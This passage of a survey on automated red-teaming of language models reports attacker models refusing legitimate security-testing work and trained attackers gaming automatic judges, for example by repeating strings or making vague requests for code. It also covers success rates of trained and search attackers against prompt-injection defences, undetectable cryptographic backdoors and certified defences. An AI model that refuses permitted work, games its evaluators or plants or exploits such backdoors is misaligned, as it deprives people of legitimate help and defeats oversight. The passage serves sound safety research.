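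PSRO's convergence proof sets no limit on the number of rounds, so it holds even if an attacker has only a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a failure on each attempt. In practice, if ten attackers each start afresh and make 100,000 attempts, there is a 37% chance that none of them finds the failure. The greedy bound on coverage is stricter because it requires each new attacker to achieve at least a fraction *b* of the best possible gain. If this rare failure is the only one left and the attacker never triggers it, *b* is zero and the bound does not guarantee any progress in that round.

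The one-in-a-million failure rate depends on the attacker as much as on the target. An attacker who already knew the right trick might trigger the same failure in half of their attempts.

Long conversations make successes rarer still. *There are Levels to It* (2025) points out that an attack spread over many turns is rewarded only at the end. If an attack needs five suitable moves in a row, and the untrained attacker has a one-in-ten chance of making each, only one conversation in 100,000 succeeds. The paper addresses this by training the attacker at two levels. One learns which kind of message to send, and the other learns how much each token contributed to the result.

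Yin and colleagues address this by training attackers against easier models first, but the results depend heavily on which models they use. Attackers that started on GPT-4o-mini and then moved to Luna succeeded on 1.4% of tasks within ten tries, compared with 87.5% for those that started on GPT-5-nano. For Terra, moving directly from GPT-5-nano gave 1.6%, while adding Luna as an intermediate step gave 45.0%. A tester who had tried only the poor sequences would have greatly underestimated the models' failure rates, and the low figures would have looked plausible. Yin and colleagues therefore freeze the attacker before each stage and check that it sometimes succeeds against the next model, which takes far less compute than a failed training run.

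### Attackers that settle for too little

Training can also stop at a *local optimum*, where every small change to the attacker makes it worse, although a very different attacker would do better. Suppose one style of attack works 40% of the time, and the untrained attacker uses it in one attempt out of ten. Another style works 90% of the time, but the attacker uses it only once in 100,000 attempts. A batch of 1,000 attempts contains about 40 successes of the weaker style and has less than a 1% chance of containing any success of the stronger one. Training therefore reinforces the weaker style, and each update makes other styles rarer.

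Wallace and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained attackers without letting the defender learn, as a frozen target requires. These attackers worked mainly against the model they had trained on and were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. OpenAI published no figures for this comparison.

An attacker's success rate can depend as much on its training algorithm as on the target model. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark test in which attackers trained with a standard algorithm succeeded in 11% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano. Two algorithms designed for sparse rewards reached 86% and 95% against the same model. A tester who had used only the standard algorithm could easily have mistaken 11% for the model's true vulnerability.

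In some simple games, researchers can calculate the exact best response and measure how far a learned one falls short. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports this comparison for a simplified form of two-player poker. Against an opponent that played at random, the learned response won 98.9% of what the exact best response would have won. Against an opponent that always called, one of the simplest strategies in poker, it won only 69%. A hand-built search method won 64.6% against the random player and 99.1% against the caller. Neither method's result against one opponent indicated how well it would do against the other.

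When training is stuck at a local optimum, PSRO's convergence proof no longer applies, because it requires that further training have a realistic chance of finding the available improvement. The greedy bound still holds in weaker form if each attacker achieves a known fraction of the best possible gain. For instance, if every attacker achieved 69% of that gain, the guarantee would fall from 63% to about 50% of the best pool's coverage. But poker is no basis for expecting a language model to achieve that fraction.

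### Capacity, access and refusal

An attacker may be too weak to carry out the best attack even with perfect training. Timbers and colleagues compared two learners in Leduc poker, a tiny version of the game. Against a random opponent, a learner with a separate table entry for every situation won 99.6% of what the exact best response would win, while a neural network, which has to generalise across situations, won 85.9%.

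In a similar comparison between language models at OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red the same ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones. If GPT-5.5 had been the only attacker, its plateau would have looked like a sign that few failures remained.

The coverage bounds give no protection against limited capacity, because they compare a pool only with others that the available attackers could form.

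Rules about goals and access also limit which attackers training can produce. During training, GPT-Red could usually change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and in jailbreak tasks OpenAI rejected attacks that didn't resemble a plausible conversation. These rules keep the test realistic, but more training under them won't teach the attacker the attacks they exclude. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, and that people may find classes of attack that it doesn't consider.

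The attacker may also refuse to attack, because most capable language models are safety-trained themselves. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports on an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that chooses and runs attacks for a human operator. According to Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of its developers, the agent sometimes refused legitimate testing work because the underlying model took the operator's goal to be harmful. Highly aligned models declined to work on subjects such as self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so Dreadnode used Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 as the attacker.

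An attacker's refusals are especially damaging because they exclude the failure modes that testers would weight most heavily. If the refused subjects carry 40% of the total weight, coverage can't exceed 60%, however many attackers with the same refusals join the pool. Careless logging may also count a refusal as an attack that the target resisted. For some of its controlled experiments, OpenAI avoided the problem by starting from an internal model trained only to be helpful.

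### An error that testers can't measure

The guarantees for imperfect attackers are less useful because testers don't know how imperfect theirs are. They can estimate how much a new attacker gains, but the fraction *b* in the greedy bound also depends on the gain from the best possible attacker, which they haven't found.

If a new attacker adds 0.05 to coverage and no attacker could have added more, *b* is 1. If another attacker could have added 0.25, *b* is 0.2, and a pool built from steps of that quality is guaranteed only about 18% of the best coverage. Both cases produce the same test results. The results are also the same when a new attacker adds nothing, whether because no attacker could have found more failures or because *b* is zero.

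Training a better attacker gives only an upper bound on *b*. If the new attacker adds 0.25 where the earlier one added 0.05, *b* was at most 0.2 in that round, and it may have been lower because a still better attacker may exist. The same problem affects the bound with a fixed error ε and the Frank–Wolfe bound. Both inequalities remain true, but nobody knows the value to put into them. Estimates from samples can show how often the existing attackers would find something new, but they don't supply that value either.

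### Triggers hidden on purpose

With enough effort, a better attacker may find a naturally rare failure, but cryptography can hide a failure so well that no feasible amount of effort would find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes hiding a *backdoor* this way. A backdoor is a mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger.

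Goldwasser and colleagues' most general construction adds a digital signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The owner of a private key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the private key is computationally infeasible. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever output the key's owner wants. Otherwise, its output is unchanged.

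The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography generally requires the same assumption. If it holds, no efficient procedure that only queries the model can find even one input on which it differs from the original. This includes any attacker that testers could feasibly train. Using a larger pool or training in stages doesn't help, because an almost correct signature fails just as a random one does. For a 128-bit secret, one guess has about one chance in 3 × 10^38 of being right.

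Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature checker but still couldn't produce a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues also hide the backdoor's presence in certain simple networks with one hidden layer, by tampering only with the random numbers used to build them. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish such a network from a clean one, even with the weights and the training data. But with this second method, anyone who sees one triggered input can make others.

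*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of hiding to neural networks in general. It assumes that the developer obfuscates the finished network, rewriting it in an unreadable form that computes the same outputs. The proof needs a very strong form of obfuscation, and the version for language models also needs a method of hiding messages in ordinary text. The paper describes the constructions as purely theoretical.

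*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that compiles cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The construction is meant to prevent even a defender who can read the weights from eliciting the hidden behaviour. Weight access alone is therefore not a general defence against planted triggers.

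A defender could instead try to recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game in which the attacker must be able to plant a randomly chosen trigger. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But they prove, again assuming strong obfuscation, that none exists for the class of all circuits of practical size.

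### How natural failures differ

All these constructions need someone who controls the model's training or weights and holds a secret key. Ordinary failures have no key, so anyone who finds one can exploit it. Goldwasser and colleagues draw this distinction and add that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor even where the honest training method would leave no natural adversarial examples. Their backdoors also need much smaller changes to the input than natural adversarial examples typically do.

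The guarantees also depend on how a trigger enters the model. Kaneko proves that attackers who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples can't create a trigger with cryptographic protection. If a model can learn the rule for recognising the trigger from labelled examples, a defender can recover that rule by running the same training on similar examples. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too.

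Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the models learned it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both the models and the defender stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The models had largely memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

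This result is less reassuring for someone testing a frozen target, because Kaneko's defender starts with examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, while the tester's whole difficulty is finding the first trigger. Kaneko also used an existing search method to propose likely triggers from the weights of a backdoored model. The method worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but when ten strings all had to appear together, most runs failed to recover the rule within 10,000 examples.

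The cryptographic results show that no test can certify every possible model by attacking it, but they don't show that safety training leaves failures of this kind. For a developer who trusts its own training process, the one-in-a-million failure is the more realistic worry. A customer testing a model from an untrusted supplier also has to consider a planted trigger, which could be present even if a pool of attackers finds nothing.

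### Stronger attackers and access to the weights

Testers can narrow the gap even if they can't measure it. Bighashdel and colleagues note that estimates of regret become more accurate as the method for finding responses improves. A strong attacker can also serve as the starting point for the next test. Yin and colleagues' attacker, trained against Terra, broke six other models on 21.8% to 95.4% of tasks within ten tries, without further training. The untrained attacker had succeeded on no tasks against five of them and on 0.2% against the sixth. Further training against one of the six, Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, raised the success rate from 35.5% to 82.3%.

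Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring a target's strength by how much training an attacker needs to break it, since two players may both have a fatal weakness that is much harder to find in one than in the other. For a language model, this would mean reporting the amount of attacker training along with the success rate.

Access to the weights lets testers probe a model more severely than any input could. Che and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters and applied eight methods meant to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They then tried to recover that knowledge with five attacks that changed only the input and six that altered the model's weights or internal activations. The original model answered 70% of the test questions correctly. After the most successful removal method, it answered 26% correctly, about the level of guessing. The best input attack raised this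 only to 28%, but the best attack on the weights or activations raised it to 66%.

For all eight methods, the best tampering attack recovered more than the best input attack. Testers could therefore use tampering to make a deliberately pessimistic estimate of what an unknown input attack might achieve, which partly replaces the missing upper bound. The estimate isn't a proven upper bound, because on the original model the best input attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. It can also be far too pessimistic, since retraining may restore abilities that no prompt could bring out. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build backdoors that survive retraining, so retraining doesn't reliably expose or remove a planted trigger.

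### What certified defences cover

Certified defences provide a proven limit on attack success, but only for a precisely defined set of inputs. Many rely on *randomised smoothing*, which runs the model on randomly altered copies of an input and combines the answers. If two inputs are very similar, their altered copies are too, so the combined answers can't differ much.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that smoothing with noise of size σ neutralises any trigger that changes the input by much less than σ, even in a classifier built by an adversary. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, and raising σ makes the classifier less accurate.

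Certificates for text often measure changes by the number of words or characters altered. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies that a model's prediction survives word-level changes such as synonym replacement. It reports stronger guarantees with less computation than earlier methods, which needed many samples and gave loose bounds. Such a certificate covers rewordings close to a particular prompt, but it doesn't establish that the model's answer to that prompt was safe.

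*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) identifies a defence called SmoothLLM as the first with a formal certificate against jailbreaks. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the jailbreak worked. Its proof assumes that an attack always fails once at least *k* characters of the text that the attacker added have changed. If each copy has probability α of containing that many changes, the chance that most of *N* copies block the attack (for odd *N*) is

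$$\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With five copies and α = 0.8, the guarantee is 94%. This assumes that a sufficiently altered attack always fails. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* instead allows some probability that it still succeeds. If that probability were 20%, the chance of blocking a copy would fall from 0.8 to 0.64, and the guarantee for five copies would fall to about 75%. This kind of proof works well for attacks made of fragile strings of characters. A persuasive request in plain English may still work after many typing errors, in which case the guarantee is weak.

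The same limits apply to models that accept images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that certificates are best suited to single components, such as the image encoder, against changes of limited size. Certifying a whole system that writes text and follows instructions remains difficult, so most attacks on its safety training fall outside current guarantees.

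## Experiments with one trained attacker

Since certificates cover so few attacks, most evidence about a frozen target comes from attacking it. Experiments show that a single trained attacker finds many failures that a fixed list of prompts misses, but that its attacks can become more alike as it becomes more successful.

### Failures that fixed tests miss

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. Three add protective wording to the prompt, three retrain the model on examples of attacks, four put a separate filter around the model, and two rely on a secret check that an injected instruction should disrupt. For each defence, they picked the attackers they thought most likely to succeed from four kinds: a gradient method that uses the model's internals, a trained attacker, a search attacker and people. More than 500 people entered the competition that supplied the human attacks.

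The trained attacker was tested against four of the defences. It started as a language model without safety training and could read the methods section of the paper that proposed each defence. In each session it made five attempts at one task, seeing the target's output and a score after each. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt. It succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model to resist jailbreaks, and StruQ, which trains the model to ignore instructions hidden in data. The fourth defence was Data Sentinel, a detector whose developers had reported that it missed almost no injections. The trained attacker got past it every time and made the target perform the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

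Nasr and colleagues attacked AI agents with a search method and with human attackers. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, had reported that a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attacker succeeded 96% of the time. The table gives the same comparison for two other models on 80 agent tasks, with and without added defences.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
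|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the search attacker succeeded on three quarters of the tasks. A tester who had used only the fixed attack would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe.

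The comparison favours the search attacker, which had up to 800 queries per task, compared with a single ready-made template. When it succeeded, however, it usually needed far fewer, with a median of 13 to 110 queries before the first success, depending on the model and defence. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacker tried, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Part of the gap arises because many people attacked each scenario independently, while the search ran only once.

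Against Data Sentinel, the attacker's early attempts all scored low. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked, and it then improved rapidly, so a tester who had stopped before then would have seen no failures. Against StruQ, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

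Other experiments with trained attackers had similar results. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), two template attacks succeeded 0.5% to 6.2% of the time against two older models, and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning did substantially better. After Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, it also became more effective against the newer Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta had reported was more resistant to injections.

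### How GRPO trains an attacker

Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each instruction, the attacker writes a group of *G* attempts, and attempt *i* receives a reward *r*_i, which is often just 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO then gives each attempt an *advantage*,

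$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\eta},$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward, σ_r is the standard deviation of its rewards, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

In a group of 16 attempts with one success, the success has an advantage of nearly 4 and each failure about −0.25. With eight successes, the advantages are about +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. With 15 successes, each success has an advantage of about 0.25 and the one failure nearly −4. When all 16 attempts score the same, every advantage is zero, so the attacker learns nothing from that group. Sixteen copies of one successful attack get the same zero advantage as sixteen different successful attacks, so the formula does not favour variety.

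The advantage enters a loss that training tries to minimise. In a common version, one attempt of |*y*| tokens contributes

$$\mathcal L=\frac1C\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\Big[-\min\big(\rho_tA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_i\big)+\beta\,(e^{\delta_t}-\delta_t-1)\Big].$$

Here ρ_t is the probability the attacker now gives token *t*, divided by the probability it gave before the update. The clip removes the incentive to raise a successful token's probability, or lower an unsuccessful one's, by more than 20% in one update. The last term penalizes straying from the reference model, and δ_t is the logarithm of the ratio of the reference model's probability for the token to the attacker's. The constant *C* gives every token the same weight, however long the attack.

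Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how maximising expected reward can lead to narrowing. They reduce the problem to a choice among outcomes, where outcome *i* has probability *p*_i and advantage *a*_i, meaning its reward minus the current average. If training follows the slope of expected reward exactly,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j.$$

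Suppose that two kinds of attack always succeed and all others fail. Their advantages are equal, but the kind that the attacker already uses more often gets a bigger push because its probability is higher. This makes it more common still, so its next push is even bigger. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable. In their test on a small grid with four equally rewarding regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness. However, the push weakens as failures become rare, because the advantage of a successful attack approaches zero. The equation alone therefore doesn't determine how far an attacker's range of attacks will narrow in a training run of limited length.

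The penalty for straying from the reference model should counteract this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that if the reference model gives every possible output some probability, so does the best policy under the penalty. But that probability can be tiny. If one attack succeeds more often than another by a margin Δ, training to the optimum multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(Δ/β). For β = 0.005 and a margin of 10 percentage points, the factor is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. This is only a rough guide, since GRPO applies the penalty token by token and stops well before the optimum, but it suggests that such a light penalty does little to preserve an attack that works slightly less often.

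Because a heavier penalty would hold back the search for new attacks, *PISmith* (2026) replaces the penalty with a bonus for randomness. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) tests a similar bonus on attackers trained for 200 steps. Two measures of diversity rose modestly and the success rate fell by about ten percentage points, but when the researchers read the attacks, they found no meaningful recovery of variety. They concluded that the attacker narrows to the strategies that earn rewards, and that making its word choice more random doesn't change this.

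### Success rises while variety falls

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce and measure this narrowing. The attacker was the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the target was the smaller Phi-4-mini-instruct, and the judge was a published classifier built on Llama 2. The harmful requests, known as behaviours, came from the public benchmark AdvBench; 96 were used for training and 26 for measuring progress. In each iteration the attacker wrote 16 attacks for every training behaviour, or 1,536 in all, and GRPO then updated it once. The only reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. The attacker's instructions mentioned no strategies, so it had to find its own.

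In this first study, Tava also trained the target, after every second attacker update, to refuse attacks that had worked. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates. After each attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of the 26 development behaviours, and Tava scored them against the original target.

Tava measured variety with an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. For behaviour *b*, let *d*_b(*u*) be the average cosine distance between pairs of valid attacks after update *u*. *Attack diversity retention* (ADR) compares these distances with those of the untrained attacker:

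$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

An ADR of 1 means the attacks on each behaviour are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread. Tava decided in advance to count an attacker as narrowed if the whole 95% confidence interval for its ADR was below 0.75 and its attacks had become more successful.

All three runs met this test at the end, with ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The share of behaviours on which the first attack worked rose from 4% to 85% in one run, and from zero to 58% and 77% in the others. By the last update, at least one of the eight attacks worked on every behaviour in every run, so a tester who followed only that figure would have missed the narrowing.

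Two of the attackers became more varied before they narrowed, with ADR peaking at 1.41 and 1.66, and none fell below 0.75 before the tenth update. Some of the fall in ADR came from attacks growing longer during training, because the encoder placed long attacks closer together even before training began. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final ADRs were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided to end training after seeing that all three intervals had dropped below 0.75, so the final intervals are somewhat less reliable than they look.

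The mix of strategies also changed during training. Each successful attack was automatically assigned to one of seven broad families. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals made up 14% of successes over the first three updates and 63% over the last three, while requests to put the content in another format fell from 53% to 16%. Fictional or hypothetical framing was the most common family at the last update of every run, but its share was 79% in one run and 32% in another, where another family made up 30%. A pool of these three attackers would therefore contain some variety, but less than one might expect from three independent searches.

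### What freezing the target does

These runs did not show whether the attacker's range of attacks had narrowed because the target was learning to block the others. Tava tested this in a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), with one new run for each of three set-ups. In the first, the target learned as before; in the second, it stayed frozen; and in the third, it learned but the attacker's learning rate was halved. The success rates in the table are shares of all attacks on the development behaviours, again scored against the original target.

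| | Learning target | Frozen target | Learning target, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 iterations | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 iterations | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Success rate after 12 iterations | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Success rate after 24 iterations | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

The attacker trained against the frozen target lost half its spread by iteration 12. The attacker trained against a learning target lost spread more slowly, but by iteration 24 the difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance. The first attacker's faster progress explains only part of the early gap. At checkpoints where between 50% and 60% of attacks succeeded, ADR still averaged 0.64 with the frozen target and 0.87 with the learning one, although each average covers only a few checkpoints.

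The gap at iteration 12 is probably exaggerated. At the same point in the first study, the three runs with a learning target had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70, so 0.891 is unusually high. The frozen-target run is still well below all four learning-target runs, but with one run per set-up, chance could explain a good deal of the gap. The two set-ups were identical for the first two iterations, before the target's first update, and their ADRs still differed by 0.16. Tava had planned the comparison only up to iteration 12 and extended it to 24 after those results were known, so the later figures are exploratory.

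The attacker narrowed even when its target was frozen, so someone testing a frozen model cannot assume that narrowing is a side effect of a moving target. The attacker trained against the frozen target also ended with a lower success rate on that target than the attacker trained against a learning target.

### Six possible causes

Tava considered six explanations for the narrowing, each tied to a different point in the training loop.

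One possible cause was how the program chose its training data. Each update used at most 512 attacks, drawn at random from those with a nonzero advantage, and an unlucky draw might have favoured one kind of attack. But the chosen attacks were as varied as the full set, which rules this out.

Another possible explanation was that a few very large updates had moved the attacker into a narrow region that it never left. Such updates may have helped start the narrowing, but they can't be its main cause, because the run with the halved learning rate had only small updates and still lost about 30% of its spread. In support of the explanation, the frozen-target run had an enormous update at iteration 2, and the three runs narrowed in the same order as the size of their largest early updates.

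A third possible explanation for the fall is the measurement itself. Adjusting for length raised the final ADRs to 0.68 for the learning target, 0.57 for the frozen one and 0.84 at half the learning rate, so longer attacks again explain part of the fall. A second measure, which counts how many three-word sequences two attacks share, showed no decline. It could hardly have shown one, because two attacks on the same behaviour shared very few sequences even at the first iteration, and what the attacks came to share was mostly their opening. By the last four iterations, between 80% and 92% of the attacks on the frozen target began with the same four words. If two 55-word attacks have only those four words in common, they share two of 104 distinct three-word sequences. The second measure therefore doesn't refute the narrowing, but the evidence for it comes largely from one encoder, and a different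 encoder might find more variety in what follows the opening.

Strategy labels can also mislead, in the opposite direction. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of strategy families became more even during training while attacks within each family grew more alike, so a tester who counted families would have reported greater variety.

The fourth explanation, that a learning target blocks the attacker's alternatives, fails because the attacker also narrowed against a frozen target. In this experiment, updating the target delayed narrowing by about six iterations. Each update was only about 12 optimisation steps, and a target that learned faster might have had a different effect.

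Two compatible explanations remain. Some attacks work better than others, even when the target never changes. Tava matched each attack with the most similar one on the same behaviour from the previous iteration. Over iterations 2 to 12, attacks whose earlier match had succeeded were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. This advantage was almost the same in all three runs, and updating the target made no clear difference to it. In the last six iterations of the frozen-target run, 60% of attacks with the most common opening succeeded, compared with 47% of the others.

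The reward would then amplify this advantage, because GRPO makes successful attacks more probable, and these were less varied than valid attacks as a whole. In the three earlier runs, the average distance between successful attacks was smaller than that between all valid attacks at every one of the 72 updates, including the first. In the newer run with a learning target, attacks with the most common opening earned positive advantages on average over iterations 9 to 14, while that opening was becoming dominant. From iteration 17, their average advantage was near zero and attacks with other openings had clearly negative ones, so training had moved from favouring the most common opening to discouraging the others.

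Lone successes may have set the direction of the attackers' narrowing early on, but they can't explain why it continued. A lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of nearly 4, and groups with a single success supplied between 45% and 66% of the positive advantage over the first three updates of the earlier runs. By the last three updates, their share was below 8%, but the attackers were still narrowing.

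Evidence for the amplifying step is indirect. Tava didn't measure whether an update made particular attacks more probable, and didn't change the reward to see whether narrowing stopped. If the explanation is right, a strategy family that is overrepresented among successes should become more common in the next iteration. The correlation between overrepresentation and this increase was close to zero in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). It was 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30 in the three newer ones, which fits the explanation better, but each value comes from a single run.

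It is also unclear why the leading style has an advantage. It might exploit a real weakness in the target, or it might produce answers that the judge wrongly counts as harmful. Tava used one automatic judge and no human check, so the results don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters to developers because an attacker that has converged on a judge error hasn't found a failure in the target. Testing the same attacks with a second judge and on a second target would help distinguish the two explanations.

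### An attacker that stayed varied

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a general-purpose attacker whose results seem to contradict these findings. They also used GRPO, and their best attacker raised the success rate on goals it had trained on from 33.9% to 85%. On six kinds of goal it hadn't seen, the rate rose from 20.9% to 29.4%. Among their trained models, those with higher success rates also tended to produce more varied successful attacks.

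The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Padmakumar and colleagues compared different trained attackers with each other, while Tava followed one attacker over time. Padmakumar and colleagues also found that the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied on average than those of their best trained models. Both groups therefore found some loss of variety from training, but they differ on how much. The trend across attackers is also weak evidence, since the main comparison covers only the best attacker for each of three training targets, and each came from a single run.

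Differences in the instructions could explain much of the remaining gap. Each instruction in the NVIDIA study combined a specific example of the goal with a suggested way of disguising the request, and the trained attackers tended to follow both, so the variety in their attacks came from the instructions. Tava's attacker received only the behaviour and had to choose a strategy itself. The team's early experiments support this explanation. Attackers trained on one goal at a time, with an automatic detector as the judge, produced simpler attacks and more often exploited the detector. One learned to make vague requests for a script because the detector checked only whether the answer contained code.

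The two studies also measured different kinds of variety. Tava compared attacks written from the same instruction, while Padmakumar and colleagues compared all the successful attacks on a goal, which came from many different instructions. An attacker that always wrote the same attack for a given instruction would score zero on Tava's measure but could still score well on the other.

Repetition during training may also matter. Tava's attacker wrote 384 attacks for each of its 96 training behaviours over 24 iterations. The best NVIDIA attacker wrote far more attacks in total, but only about 15 for each of its 36,220 instructions, so it had much less opportunity to settle on one answer to a particular instruction. It may still have lost some breadth, because its success on some of the unseen goals peaked before the end of training. Padmakumar and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting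 to the training goals. The penalty for straying from the reference model can't account for the difference between the two attackers, since its weight was lower in the NVIDIA study (0.001) than in Tava's (0.005).

If the instructions explain the gap, testers can keep an attacker varied by giving it varied instructions, but it will then mainly explore examples and disguises that a person or another model has already produced. To test this explanation, a researcher could train Tava's attacker on NVIDIA's kind of instructions against the same frozen target and measure how much its attacks vary within each instruction and across instructions.

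## Experiments that train each attacker away from the last

To find attacks that an attacker's instructions don't suggest, testers can train it to avoid repeating its own earlier attacks or those of previous attackers. OpenAI rewarded an attacker for attacks that differed from its earlier ones. Researchers at Stanford and the research lab Transluce penalised prompts that earlier attackers were likely to write. Researchers at the Korean university KAIST and the Canadian institute Mila repaired the target between rounds so that old attacks no longer earned a reward.

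### Differing from earlier attempts

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI first had a language model write thousands of goals, then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to reach them. Some goals came from giving the model a few samples and asking for hundreds more, and others from rewriting records of people trying to misuse a chatbot. Each goal came with an example attack, which seldom worked, and a yes-or-no question about the target's answer, such as whether it urges daily exercise. A judge's probability of "yes" served as a reward. Because each goal had its own question, the team could train attackers for indirect prompt injection, where no single classifier can tell a hijacked answer from a proper one.

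The attacker made five attempts at each goal in a row. After each attempt, a message reported whether it had worked and whether it was too similar to earlier ones, and asked for a new attack. The reward for an attempt was a product of four scores:

$$R=R_{success}\times R_{example}\times R_{difference}\times R_{length}.$$

R_example applies to the first attempt and measures how close it stays to the example attack, which keeps the attacker on the goal's subject. R_difference applies to later attempts. R_length falls from 1 to 0.5 as an attack gets longer, because attackers could otherwise make their attacks look varied by padding them. Because the scores are multiplied together, an attacker can't make up for repeating itself by succeeding more often.

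An encoder will rate two attacks on different subjects as different even if they use the same trick. Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the part of each encoding that reflects the goal. Let φ(*x*) be the list of numbers that the encoder gives for attack *x*, and let *P* be the projection onto the space spanned by the encodings of the example attacks in the batch. The remainder, φ_s(*x*) = φ(*x*) − φ(*x*)*P*, mostly reflects style. The difference score for attempt *T* is then

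$$R_{difference}=1-\max_{t<T}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(\varphi_s(x_t),\varphi_s(x_T)\big),$$

where sim is cosine similarity, and the training program rescales the result within each batch. Only the most similar earlier attempt counts, so alternating between two styles earns nothing after the second attempt.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training. The jailbreak experiments used 5,000 training goals and 654 test goals, and the injection experiments used 4,664 and 1,102. OpenAI's moderation classifier determined whether a jailbreak succeeded. At test time, every attacker made ten attempts per goal. The table gives averages over three training runs, and higher variety scores mean less similar attacks.

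| Attacker | Jailbreaks: overall variety | Jailbreaks: style variety | Jailbreaks: success | Injections: style variety | Injections: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% | 0.78 | 2% |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | – | – |
| Penalised for repeating recent batches | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | – | – |
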